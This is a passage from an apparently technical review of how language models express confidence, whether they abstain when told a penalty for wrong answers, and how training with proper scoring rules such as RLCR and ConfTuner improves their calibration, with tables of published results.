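Training on final answers alone clearly taught the model something about which steps were doubtful. The minimum worked better than the product, although for whole responses the product had the lower Brier score. If the logarithm is natural, a gain of 0.301 means flagging raised the ratio of correct to wrong steps by about 35%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's figure is close to zero because it almost never stated a low confidence.

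The confidence figures were still poor as probabilities. None of the four models had a better Brier score than it would have had by always stating its average accuracy as its confidence. The reward helps to explain this, because it is strictly proper for the combined figure but not for the individual steps. Ten steps at 80% have about the same product as nine at 100% and one at 11%, so they receive about the same joint score. With the minimum, only the least certain step's confidence affects the reward.

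The comparison between models is also imprecise, because each model divided its solutions into steps in its own way. In one sample from the model trained with the minimum, the second of three steps states only that the derivation in the first is correct, and it has 100% confidence. A judge that counts such a step as a correct claim gives the model credit for a step that adds nothing to the solution.

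### Hedged wording

Answer-or-abstain grading gives no credit for a hedge such as "probably". For example, the instructions for SimpleQA's grader list as correct a reply that begins "most people would say" and then gives the right names.

Grouping answers by meaning can also discard hedges. The grouping prompt in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tells the model to treat "Jupiter" and "I think it's Jupiter" as equivalent. That is sensible for identifying the answer, but the evaluator then has to measure the doubt separately.

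Research on linguistic calibration assigns probabilities to phrases that express confidence. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) takes its values from a meta-analysis by Vogel and colleagues of how people interpret 35 expressions, from "impossible" to "definite". *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) builds its own lexicon with language models. One model lists hedging phrases, another writes 20 sentences with each phrase about things nobody can check, and evaluator models rate how confident each sentence sounds. The method summarizes the ratings for each phrase, up to 180 of them, as a Beta distribution over values between 0 and 1.

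Keeping the whole curve is useful because readers disagree about what a phrase means. If their interpretations of "probably" have mean m and variance v, the average Brier loss over readers is the loss at m plus v. Suppose half of them understand 60% and half understand 80%. The mean is 70% and the variance is 0.01, so writing "probably" instead of "70%" adds 0.01 to the average loss whether the answer is right or wrong. That is a small increase to accept for natural prose, though vaguer phrases would add more.

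Human ratings are a better source for a lexicon than models' ratings, which may not match how readers understand the phrases. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) finds that language models rank probability words in much the same order as people do but assign higher probabilities to both negative and positive phrases. If a lexicon puts a phrase at 40% but people take it to mean 25%, a model that uses the phrase for answers that are right 40% of the time will be scored as calibrated even though it misleads readers.

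The conversion also can't add doubt that the model didn't express. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews earlier findings that models hedge rarely, apparently because they favor sounding helpful and decisive, and that they use hedging words inconsistently. Some methods train models to hedge more when their answers to the same question vary more. A model trained this way reports its own variability faithfully, but if it gives the same false name every time, it will do so without a hedge. Scoring the converted phrases against correct answers would expose the error.

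### Matching the method to the answer

For short factual answers, a single stated confidence with the joint score is the safer default, because it needs no list of alternatives and tolerates a few grading errors. Threshold scoring also suits them when the grader's false-rejection rate is far below 1 − t, which in practice requires checking the grader by hand before using t = 0.9.

For long answers, the choice of method depends on whether a partly correct answer is useful. A program or proof with one wrong step may be worthless, so either method can score it as a single answer. A biography with one wrong date is still useful, and threshold scoring against a fixed list of facts rewards a model for leaving out claims that are too likely to be wrong. Confidence figures for each claim suit a reader who wants to find and check the doubtful ones.

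Evaluators should score hedged prose with a proper scoring rule, using a published lexicon based on human ratings to convert hedges into probabilities. For a threshold score, they can apply the cutoff to the converted probability, so that "probably" counts as an answer at t = 0.5 and as an abstention at t = 0.9.

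## Whether models follow a stated penalty

An open rubric is useful only if models change their behaviour when the stated penalty changes. Kalai and colleagues tested this in February 2026 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They first ran the questions alone, then added a rubric that set the penalty for a wrong answer at 0, 1, 3 or 9 (thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9). At the 0.75 threshold, for example, they told the models to abstain if their probability of being correct was below 75%, and said that an abstention would count as 75% correct.

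In all cases but one, the models abstained more when the threshold rose. The table gives their average scores on the scale where abstaining earns 0. The stated-rule scores at penalties of 3 and 9 are taken directly from *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. The plain-question scores at those penalties are approximate because they are calculated from rounded scores at penalties of 0 and 1.

| Model | Penalty 1, plain | Penalty 1, stated | Penalty 3, plain | Penalty 3, stated | Penalty 9, plain | Penalty 9, stated |
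|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | −0.1 | −0.05 | −1.8 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | −0.8 | −0.31 | −3.5 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.9 | −0.17 | −3.7 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | −0.5 | −0.20 | −2.3 | −1.01 |

Stating the rule helped in every comparison, and it cut GPT-5's loss at a penalty of 9 by more than half. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models still scored below zero, which is the score for always answering "I don't know". Fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9.

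The shortfall looks much larger on the penalty scale than on the scale that the prompts described, where Gemini 3 Pro's −1.50 becomes 0.75, compared with 0.90 for constant abstention. The negative scores could come from strong overconfidence, which is how Kalai and colleagues interpret them, but a model that knew its chances and didn't apply the threshold would get negative scores too.

### Why the consistency check needed a stated rule

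Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations. The model answers the question twice, then checks whether the two answers are consistent. If they are, the system returns the first answer. Otherwise, it returns "I don't know".

On the plain questions, this check lowered every model's accuracy but raised every model's score at a penalty of 1. We can use the two measures to work out roughly how many right and wrong answers the check withheld.

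| Model | Accuracy without and with the check | Score at penalty 1 without and with the check | Right answers withheld per 100 questions | Wrong answers withheld per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 0.43, 0.52 | 10 | 19 |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 0.05, 0.28 | 7 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 0.02, 0.21 | 13 | 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 0.07, 0.14 | 3 | 10 |

Between a fifth and a third of the withheld answers were right. Withholding these lowered accuracy, which does not change when a wrong answer is withheld. The score at t = 0.5 rose because most of the withheld answers were wrong. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject a check that removed a third or more of each model's errors.

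When the rule was stated, the check raised the scores of all four models at every penalty. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5 went from 0.18 to 0.30 and Gemini 3 Pro from 0.46 to 0.55. At a penalty of 0, the prompt rules out abstaining, so Kalai and colleagues had the model pick the better of its two answers instead, which raised accuracy by one or two points. This part of the comparison changes the procedure as well as the prompt. A developer could also have the model pick the better of two answers on the plain questions, but without a stated rule the system has no information about whether the evaluator prefers a guess or an abstention.

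Disagreement between two answers is a sign of a low p, and the same arithmetic suggests that at least three of the models made too little use of the information they had about p. At a penalty of 3, the check on the plain questions gives Gemini 3 Pro about 0.34, although neither the prompt nor the check included the penalty. When the prompt stated the penalty and the model decided without the check whether to answer, it scored −0.05. GPT-5 and Grok 4 also did better with the check than with the stated penalty, while Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly worse.

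### Three explanations with the same score

A model can do badly under a stated threshold because it estimates p poorly, because it estimates p well but doesn't act on the estimate, or because it reacts to the wording of the prompt instead of the number in it.

A model's score alone can't show whether it misjudges its chances of being right or ignores the stated penalty. In the earlier example of 100 questions, the model has a 95% chance of being right on 40 questions, 60% on 30 and 20% on 30. At t = 0.75, it should answer only the first 40, for an expected score of 32. Suppose one model follows the threshold but assigns its 60% answers an 85% chance of being right. It answers 70 questions, for an expected score of 14. A second model estimates every probability exactly but answers whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong, whatever the prompt says. It answers the same 70 questions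 and has the same expected score. A third model declines every question when the prompt mentions abstaining, so it scores 0 at every threshold. That is the lowest of the three scores at t = 0.75, but at t = 0.9 it beats the second model, which still answers 70 questions and has an expected score of −70.

### The wording often matters more than the number

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* varied the wording and the threshold separately. Its 12 main models are open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They are versions of OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 from three stages of training. The models answered 500 short factual questions, with Kalai and colleagues' rubric at several thresholds and with no rubric. Each condition ran with and without a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The table gives average abstention rates for the 12 models and the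 rates for two larger ones.

| Model | Extra line | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 | No | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Average of 12 | Yes | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | No | 7% | 19% | 17% | 19% |
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 42% | 63% | 66% | 66% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | No | 9% | 66% | 67% | 66% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Yes | 57% | 79% | 80% | 80% |

At t = 0.75, the extra line raised the average from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the average by less than one point with the line and lowered it by 5.5 points without the line. The models also abstained on more than half the questions when the line appeared without any rule, so the 91% alone doesn't show that they were respecting a strict threshold.

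The average abstention rate also varied with the wording of the same 75% threshold. It was 24% when the prompt described point penalties, and 35% and 10% under two paraphrases. The rate was 55% with a line that mentioned no threshold and only told models to say "I don't know" if they did not know.

A model can follow the rule and still have a flat abstention rate. If it gives nearly all its answers less than a 50% chance of being correct, it will decline them at every threshold. This could explain the results with the extra line, but not why abstention fell without it. It also can't explain why models declined some questions at one threshold and answered them at a higher one, which no fixed estimate of p would justify. These reversals occurred on 13.5% of questions on average and on 40% for the released OLMo 3, although some could be noise, or the stated threshold could have shifted the model's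 estimate.

GPT-5 mini, a stronger model, also responded weakly to the size of a penalty. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told it the payoffs for a correct answer, a wrong answer and an abstention, then made some payoffs extreme. If a correct answer earns R, a wrong one loses β and an abstention earns γ, answering is better when p exceeds (β + γ)/(R + β). After each abstention, they asked the model for its best guess to see whether it had withheld a right or wrong answer. The questions came from PopQA, which includes many about obscure people and things.

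| Correct | Wrong | Abstain | Answer when p is above | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 48% | 90% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 94% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 91% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | never | 78% | 68% |

Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 moves the break-even confidence from 70% to 99.4%, but GPT-5 mini's behavior barely changed. Changing the reward for abstaining had a much larger effect. Yet even when abstaining earned 40 points and a correct answer earned 1, the model still gave two thirds of the correct answers it could have given.

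Kalai and colleagues' rubric also rewards abstention, yet changing the reward barely changed the small open models' behavior. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* suggests that whether a prompt rewards abstaining may matter more than the size of the reward. It also cites work by Kim and Jung in which an instruction to abstain had more effect than the size of the penalty.

Some models respond to a stated confidence threshold only when the prompt is worded in certain ways. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) told four models to abstain when their confidence was below a threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o had almost no effect on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues then tried 20 paraphrases, and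 13 of them made Gemma abstain on more than 80% of questions at the 100% threshold. The main experiment used the paraphrase that made it abstain on every question at that threshold. Gemma's results therefore show what it can do with a favourable prompt, and an evaluator who used only the first wording would have concluded that it couldn't follow a threshold.

### Whether models know which answers are doubtful

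Zong and colleagues' forced guesses show how well a model chooses which answers to withhold. In their full prompt, they state the first set of payoffs in the table above, ask for a confidence score and add five principles about truthfulness and responsibility. They compared the model's decisions with a simple alternative, keeping the same number of answers but picking those with the highest stated confidence.

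| Model | Decision by | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Model | 64% | 19% |
| GPT-5 mini | Ranking | 66% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Model | 50% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Ranking | 48% | 15% |
| Llama 3 8B | Model | 69% | 20% |
| Llama 3 8B | Ranking | 64% | 36% |

All three models withheld wrong answers far more often than right ones, so their choices to answer or abstain used some information about p. Zong and colleagues report that the gap between the two percentages is 28.7% larger on average with their prompt than with the ranking. The change was −8% for GPT-5 mini, +16% for Gemini and +78% for Llama, so most of the average gain comes from Llama, the weakest model.

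The models chose reasonably well which answers to withhold, but they withheld too few. Under the announced payoffs, answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above 70%, but only 64% of GPT-5 mini's answers were right. It would have earned about 0.34 points per question, while always abstaining earns 0.4. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have earned about 0.37 and Llama 3 8B about 0.21.

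Small open models can make the opposite error and abstain too often. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* collected the answers its 12 models gave when forbidden to abstain, and measured each model's P(True), the probability it assigns to "true" when shown its own answer. The paper recalibrated P(True) using graded answers, and a program then released an answer only if its recalibrated P(True) exceeded t. At t = 0.5, the program released 46% of the answers, and 71% of those were right. When the models decided for themselves in the "I abstain" format, they answered only 7% of the questions, with 82% accuracy. On the scale that gives credit for abstaining, the program scored 0.092 points per question above constant abstention, and the models scored 0.025 above it.

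At t = 0.5, the models' own signals therefore supported many more answers than the models gave. The program's advantage came from answering more questions. With the number of answers held fixed, P(True) showed no clear advantage over the models' own choices. At t = 0.75 and 0.9, the program's lead was small or uncertain.

The program also relied on graded answers to the same set of questions. When it was recalibrated on TriviaQA and tested on PopQA, it scored worse than always abstaining at t = 0.75. A model can therefore rank its answers usefully without reliably estimating p on a new kind of question, and applying a threshold requires that estimate.

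### From stated confidence to the decision

A model that applied the threshold to its stated confidence would answer every question where that confidence was above t and none where it was below. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, the ten models with enough data answered, on average, only 6 percentage points more often above the threshold than below it. Part of the reason is that most of them stated 90% confidence or more on almost every question, so there was little variation in confidence that could affect whether they answered.

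*Are LLM decisions faithful to verbal confidence?* (Wang, Zhou, Devic and Fu, 2026) addresses the same gap. According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, the models' abstention rate barely changed with the stated penalty, and applying the threshold to their stated confidence afterwards improved their scores. This is the expected pattern when a model's confidence contains useful information about p but the model doesn't use it to decide whether to answer.

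Kumaran and colleagues used a different measure of confidence and found a much closer connection between confidence and abstention. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into four-option questions and first asked them without offering a way to abstain. For each question, they recorded the probability the model gave to its chosen option, rescaled to match accuracy on other questions. They also asked for a confidence rating in a separate prompt. Then they asked the same questions again with abstention as a fifth option.

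GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions. The rescaled probability predicted these abstentions far better than the question's difficulty or subject did. GPT-4o was about equally likely to answer or abstain when this probability was 77%. In all four models, the confidence rating further improved the predictions, even though it was worse than the probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. A model may therefore act on partly mistaken confidence, and its decisions will look partly arbitrary to an evaluator who records only one measure of confidence.

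Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence causes abstention by altering Gemma 3 27B's internal activity while it processed the questions. They shifted the activity along a direction they had found to separate high-confidence cases from low-confidence ones. Shifting it toward low confidence raised the abstention rate to 66.5%, and shifting it toward high confidence lowered the rate to 7.0%. This is strong evidence that something encoded in that direction controls whether the model abstains. However, they defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so the direction may encode a tendency to abstain as well as confidence in the answer.

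### Applying a cutoff to a known probability

A model can use its confidence to decide whether to answer without correctly following the threshold in the prompt. When Kumaran and colleagues stated a threshold, GPT-4o abstained more often as it rose, but did not switch from answering to abstaining at the point the rule required. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when the stated threshold was about 46%, although it should have answered at every threshold up to 80%. The change was also gradual. Their fitted curve implies that, at the same confidence, GPT-4o would abstain about 24% of the time at a threshold of 10% and about 80% of the time at 90%.

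According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions at the 10% threshold. With four options, even a blind guess has a 25% chance of being right, so a model that applied the rule would never abstain at that threshold. The prompt may have contributed because it described abstaining as asking an all-knowing model for advice, which sounds better than getting no answer.

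The most direct way to rule out poor knowledge of p as an explanation is to tell the model p. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* showed each model its own earlier answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, gave the rule and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. If the stated probability is 70%, the model should give the answer at t = 0.5 and abstain at t = 0.9. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 models averaged 0.037.

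The released OLMo 3 did better than most models. With a threshold of 50%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a stated probability of 55%. With a threshold of 90%, that switching point was 68%, so raising the threshold by 40 percentage points raised the switching point by only 13.

When the prompt described an unspecified quiz question instead of a real one, the average rose to 0.18, and two of the Tulu 3 versions reached about 0.5. These models could follow the rule to some extent in the abstract, but lost most of that ability when the prompt included their own answer, partly because some didn't rely fully on the probability they were given. The Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 models gave their own P(True) about as much weight as the stated probability, so poor self-knowledge still has some effect on their results in this test.

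Larger models responded more in this test, with Qwen3-14B scoring 0.46 and Qwen3-8B scoring 0.15. But in the "I abstain" format, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased Qwen3-14B's abstention on its own answers by only 3.4 points. A model that can compare a given number with a threshold evidently doesn't always do so when it has to produce the number itself.

The figures for small models shouldn't be applied to frontier models, because Kalai and colleagues' four models, unlike the small ones, abstained more at higher thresholds. But Kalai and colleagues didn't supply p or vary the wording much, so their experiment can't show how much of the remaining loss comes from overconfidence. All four models now have successors, which may follow a threshold better.

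### What a threshold score measures besides calibration

Each design supports a different conclusion about why a model scored badly.

| Design | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Score at one stated threshold | Whether the model's answers were right often enough to be worth giving |
| Abstention rate at several thresholds | Whether the number in the prompt has any effect |
| One threshold in several wordings | How much of the abstention comes from the wording |
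| Forced guess after each abstention | Whether the model withholds its worst answers |
| Outside cutoff on the model's own confidence | Whether the model had information it didn't use |
| Probability of being right stated in the prompt | Whether the model applies the rule when it needn't estimate p |

A threshold score under an open rubric depends on how many answers the model knows, how well it can tell its correct answers from its wrong ones, whether its estimate of p is accurate near t, whether it applies the stated rule, and how it reacts to the wording. A strictly proper score of stated confidence depends on the first three and on how the model reacts to being asked for a number, but not on whether the model would act on that number.

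The score also depends on what the evaluator counts as an abstention. Many replies never say "I don't know", but a grading model may still classify them as not attempting an answer. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* compared its grading model with a fixed rule that searched for phrases such as "not sure" in the first sentence. For the released OLMo 3 at t = 0.75, switching between the two methods changed the score by 0.27 points, more than the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 at the same threshold.

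For someone who will use a model exactly as the evaluator prompted it, the score should include all of these effects, because a wrong answer is no better for the user if the model assigned it a low probability. A developer who wants to improve the score needs to know the cause. If the model misjudges p, the developer needs a better source of confidence estimates. If the model judges p well but doesn't act on it, a program can apply the cutoff instead, provided there are graded answers to similar questions. If the wording is responsible, rewriting one line of the prompt may change the score more than either of those fixes, and the evaluator should publish scores for several wordings before ranking models by any of them.

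## Training models with each kind of score

Stating the penalty in a prompt has only a limited effect on a trained model's behaviour. A developer can go further by using the score as the reward in reinforcement learning.

Many of these experiments train models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several responses to each question, and training makes those with rewards above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Only reward differences within the group affect training, which is a problem for teaching abstention.

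### One small model under both rewards

Wu, Liu and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on about 17,000 mathematics problems. In their first attempt, each training prompt stated a threshold t, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and the reward was the threshold score. They tested the model on the AIME 2024 competition problems every ten training steps, up to step 60.

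The model learned to refuse, and its share of wrong answers fell during training, but it refused about as often at low thresholds as at high ones. Its ratio of right to wrong answers also did not rise with t. At t = 0, where refusing has no benefit, it still refused, and its accuracy was often lower than that of a model trained on correctness alone. At t = 1, where any error has an infinite penalty, it still gave some wrong answers.

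Wu, Liu and colleagues then removed the threshold from the prompt, asked the model to state its confidence, and used either the joint score or the truncated log score as the reward. For the joint score they used PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older algorithm in which a second network, the critic, learns to predict the reward. The critic's training minimizes a Brier loss, so they also tested its prediction at the end of a response as a measure of confidence. In that test, they trained the model itself only on correctness.

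The table gives the results for whole responses on BeyondAIME. The calibration error is a smoothed version of ECE. The last column, calculated from the published figures, gives the average threshold score at t = 0.5 if a program withholds every answer with less than 50% confidence.

| Training reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score | Score at t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
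| None (original model) | 29.1% | 0.632 | 0.715 | 0.599 | −0.371 |
| Correctness | 36.1% | 0.560 | 0.786 | 0.518 | −0.251 |
| Joint score | 39.5% | 0.177 | 0.902 | 0.161 | 0.177 |
| Truncated log score | 36.4% | 0.174 | 0.854 | 0.179 | 0.135 |
| Correctness, with the critic's confidence | 38.7% | 0.061 | 0.881 | 0.141 | 0.184 |
| GPT-5, for comparison | 68.0% | 0.160 | 0.706 | 0.208 | 0.398 |

Both confidence rewards removed most of the calibration error and left accuracy at least as high as correctness training did. The joint score's 3.4-point lead in accuracy is weak evidence of a real improvement, because the two rows for correctness training differ by 2.6 points. The improvement in confidence is much larger. After correctness training, the model would have scored better at t = 0.5 by refusing everything, while after training on the joint score, its confidence was good enough for a program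 to select answers worth giving.

The critic had the best calibration, and it required no change to the model's reward. A developer who already trains with PPO could keep the critic and run it as a second network to get confidence estimates, although the model's own text would remain overconfident.

Wu, Liu and colleagues conclude that small models can surpass frontier models in handling uncertainty. This is true on their main measure, which is how much the ratio of right to wrong answers rises when a model withholds doubtful ones. If the published logarithms are natural, the ratio rises about 2.2-fold for the small model trained on the joint score and 1.2-fold for GPT-5. But the small model's ratio rises from 0.65 to about 1.5, while GPT-5's rises from 2.1 to 2.6. The small model is better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, but GPT-5 would still give a user more reliable answers.

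On the easier AIME problems the pattern was the same:

| Training reward | 2024 accuracy | 2024 calibration error | 2024 AUROC | 2025 accuracy | 2025 calibration error | 2025 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0% | 0.330 | 0.787 | 46.6% | 0.450 | 0.836 |
| Correctness | 70.5% | 0.223 | 0.877 | 60.8% | 0.301 | 0.886 |
| Joint score | 75.5% | 0.032 | 0.955 | 62.1% | 0.077 | 0.951 |
| Truncated log score | 70.1% | 0.075 | 0.894 | 63.8% | 0.084 | 0.900 |
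| Correctness, with the critic's confidence | 70.2% | 0.070 | 0.909 | 62.7% | 0.042 | 0.938 |

The joint score separated right from wrong answers best in both years. The log-type reward produced the largest gain from withholding answers, 3.7- to 3.9-fold, compared with 3.0- to 3.2-fold for the joint score. However, Wu, Liu and colleagues trained the log-type version with GRPO because it was more stable, so the algorithm could account for some of the difference.

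The comparison between stated thresholds and stated confidence has a similar problem. The stated-threshold run was a preliminary experiment with GRPO, while the joint-score run used PPO, and the two rewards weighted the thresholds differently. The results favour stated confidence, but they don't rule out that a model could learn to follow a threshold in the prompt.

### From mathematics to factual questions

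Wu, Liu and colleagues also tested the mathematics-trained models on SimpleQA without further training. The model trained on the joint score had an AUROC of 0.704, compared with 0.561 for the original model, and a calibration error of 0.459, compared with 0.821. Some of what the model learned about uncertainty in mathematics therefore carried over to questions about obscure facts.

The model got only 5.8% of those questions right, though, and its confidence was still far too high. Its Brier score was 0.341, whereas stating 6% confidence in every answer would have given about 0.055. A program with a 50% cutoff would have shown wrong answers to 40% to 46% of all the questions, roughly half as many as with the original model. The threshold score at t = 0.5 was still −0.40.

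The paper's abstract describes the model's calibration error as on par with Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The error is close to Gemini's 0.451 but clearly worse than Grok-4's 0.307 and GPT-5's 0.098. The critic transferred less well, with a calibration error of 0.665, although its AUROC of 0.734 was slightly higher than the joint-score model's. For both models, the change of subject hurt the ranking of answers less than it hurt the probabilities.

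### RLCR in and out of domain

Damani and colleagues tested the joint score on a wider range of tasks. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B to write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence between 0 and 1. They trained one version on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. A third of these questions lacked one of the two paragraphs needed to answer them, and another third lacked both. They trained the other version on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. They excluded problems with other kinds of answers because grading errors could make training unstable.

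They compared RLCR with training on correctness alone, and with a separate classifier, a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right. "Other subjects" in the table is an average over six datasets for the HotpotQA version and five for the mathematics version.

| Trained on | Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other subjects | ECE, other subjects | AUROC, other subjects |
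|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Original model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics | Original model | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 | 47.8% | 0.45 | 0.53 |
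| Mathematics | Correctness | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Correctness plus classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 | 52.5% | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

Models trained on correctness stated confidence that was useless for finding errors. The HotpotQA version put nearly all its answers between 90% and 100%. RLCR used the whole scale and lost less than one point of accuracy on the subject it trained on. In other subjects, it also had lower ECE than the classifier, but an average error of 21 to 25 percentage points is too large to take its stated confidence literally.

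The improvement in calibration came mainly from the reward rather than from the written analysis of doubts. When Damani and colleagues asked the correctness-trained HotpotQA model to analyse its doubts before stating a confidence, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09 and its responses shrank from 249 tokens to 113. A developer can therefore keep most of the benefit with little extra text.

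RLCR's confidence estimates in mathematics improved further when the model was first trained on 500 written analyses of possible errors. AUROC rose to 0.78, the same as the classifier's, but accuracy in other subjects dropped to 43.8%. The drop looked like lost knowledge, but the responses showed that the model had often found the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a one-line warning against this to the prompt restored accuracy to 49.8%.

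The method also improved calibration on two other open models. Compared with correctness training, it lowered ECE on HotpotQA from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B and from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B, while accuracy stayed within one point.

Lee and Lee found a larger loss of accuracy when they retrained several models on mathematics to compare RLCR with their own method. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 66.0% with RLCR and 66.6% with correctness training. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy was 52.1% with RLCR and 59.5% with correctness training, even though RLCR raised AUROC from 0.51 to 0.80. They also tested the version of Wu, Liu and colleagues' reward that combines confidence figures from the steps of a solution. It lowered accuracy by 2.1 points on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.6 on Qwen3-8B. The loss evidently differs between models, so developers should measure it.

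### Supervised training of the confidence figure

Correcting only a model's confidence doesn't require reinforcement learning. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies the Brier score directly to the probabilities a model gives to possible confidence figures. After the model writes an answer and "Confidence:", the method reads the probability of each whole number from 0 to 100 as the next token. If the answer is wrong and the model is equally likely to write 99% or 5%, the loss is the average of 0.99² and 0.05², or about 0.49. Training then shifts probability from 99% to 5%. Over many answers, the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the figure closest to its actual chance of being right.

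The training used 2,000 HotpotQA questions with one response each and took four minutes on four graphics processors. The table averages the results over HotpotQA and four other datasets.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.277 | 0.108 | 0.592 | 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.378 | 0.287 | 0.616 | 0.686 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.439 | 0.188 | 0.522 | 0.681 |

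The averages don't show that Qwen's ECE on HotpotQA, the dataset it trained on, was still high at 0.42, or that its ECE on school mathematics didn't change. Even so, the overall improvement is large and took very little computation. The trained Llama model could also judge answers from GPT-4o, whose weights Li and colleagues could not change. Its confidence in those answers had an average ECE of 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own confidence scores.

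ConfTuner's loss applies only to the confidence token, but training changes weights the model also uses to answer, so a developer still has to check accuracy afterwards. ConfTuner seems best suited to a finished model whose answers are acceptable but whose confidence is not. RLCR makes more sense when the developer already plans to train the model on correctness.

### Rewarding abstention at a fixed threshold

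A developer who wants the model to decide for itself whether to answer can reward abstention directly. In *Honesty over accuracy* (2025), Mohamadi, Wang and Li call their version reinforced hesitation. Damani and colleagues group it with other methods that reward an abstention less than a correct answer but more than a wrong one. They tested one such reward on HotpotQA, giving 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer, which is the threshold rule at t = 0.5.

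They then told the trained model never to abstain and asked for its confidence. Its accuracy was 62.1%, the same as RLCR's, but its ECE was 0.31, compared with 0.03 for RLCR and 0.37 for correctness training. Such poor calibration is expected from a reward with a single threshold. But the test doesn't measure whether the model abstains on the right questions, which the reward was meant to teach.

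Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, did let their models abstain. They trained two open models to answer questions from five retrieved Wikipedia passages, using three datasets. Their comparison methods included TruthRL, which gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. The shares in the table are calculated from their published averages, and the score is in points per 100 questions.

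| Model | Training reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score at t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 33% | 31% | 36% | 2.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | Correctness | 54% | 46% | 0% | 7.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | TruthRL | 42% | 20% | 37% | 21.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | CalibraRL | 36% | 14% | 50% | 21.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 39% | 35% | 25% | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Correctness | 55% | 45% | 0% | 10.5 |
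| Qwen2.5 7B | TruthRL | 38% | 23% | 39% | 15.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | CalibraRL | 40% | 19% | 41% | 20.9 |

Training on correctness almost eliminated abstention, as expected from the incentive argument. TruthRL's fixed penalty kept the abstention rate well away from 0% and 100% and roughly halved the share of wrong answers compared with correctness training, but it also reduced correct answers by 12 to 17 per 100 questions. At t = 0.5, the drop in wrong answers outweighs the loss of correct ones. At t = 0.75, all eight rows would score below zero, so a user with that threshold would need a model trained with a larger penalty.

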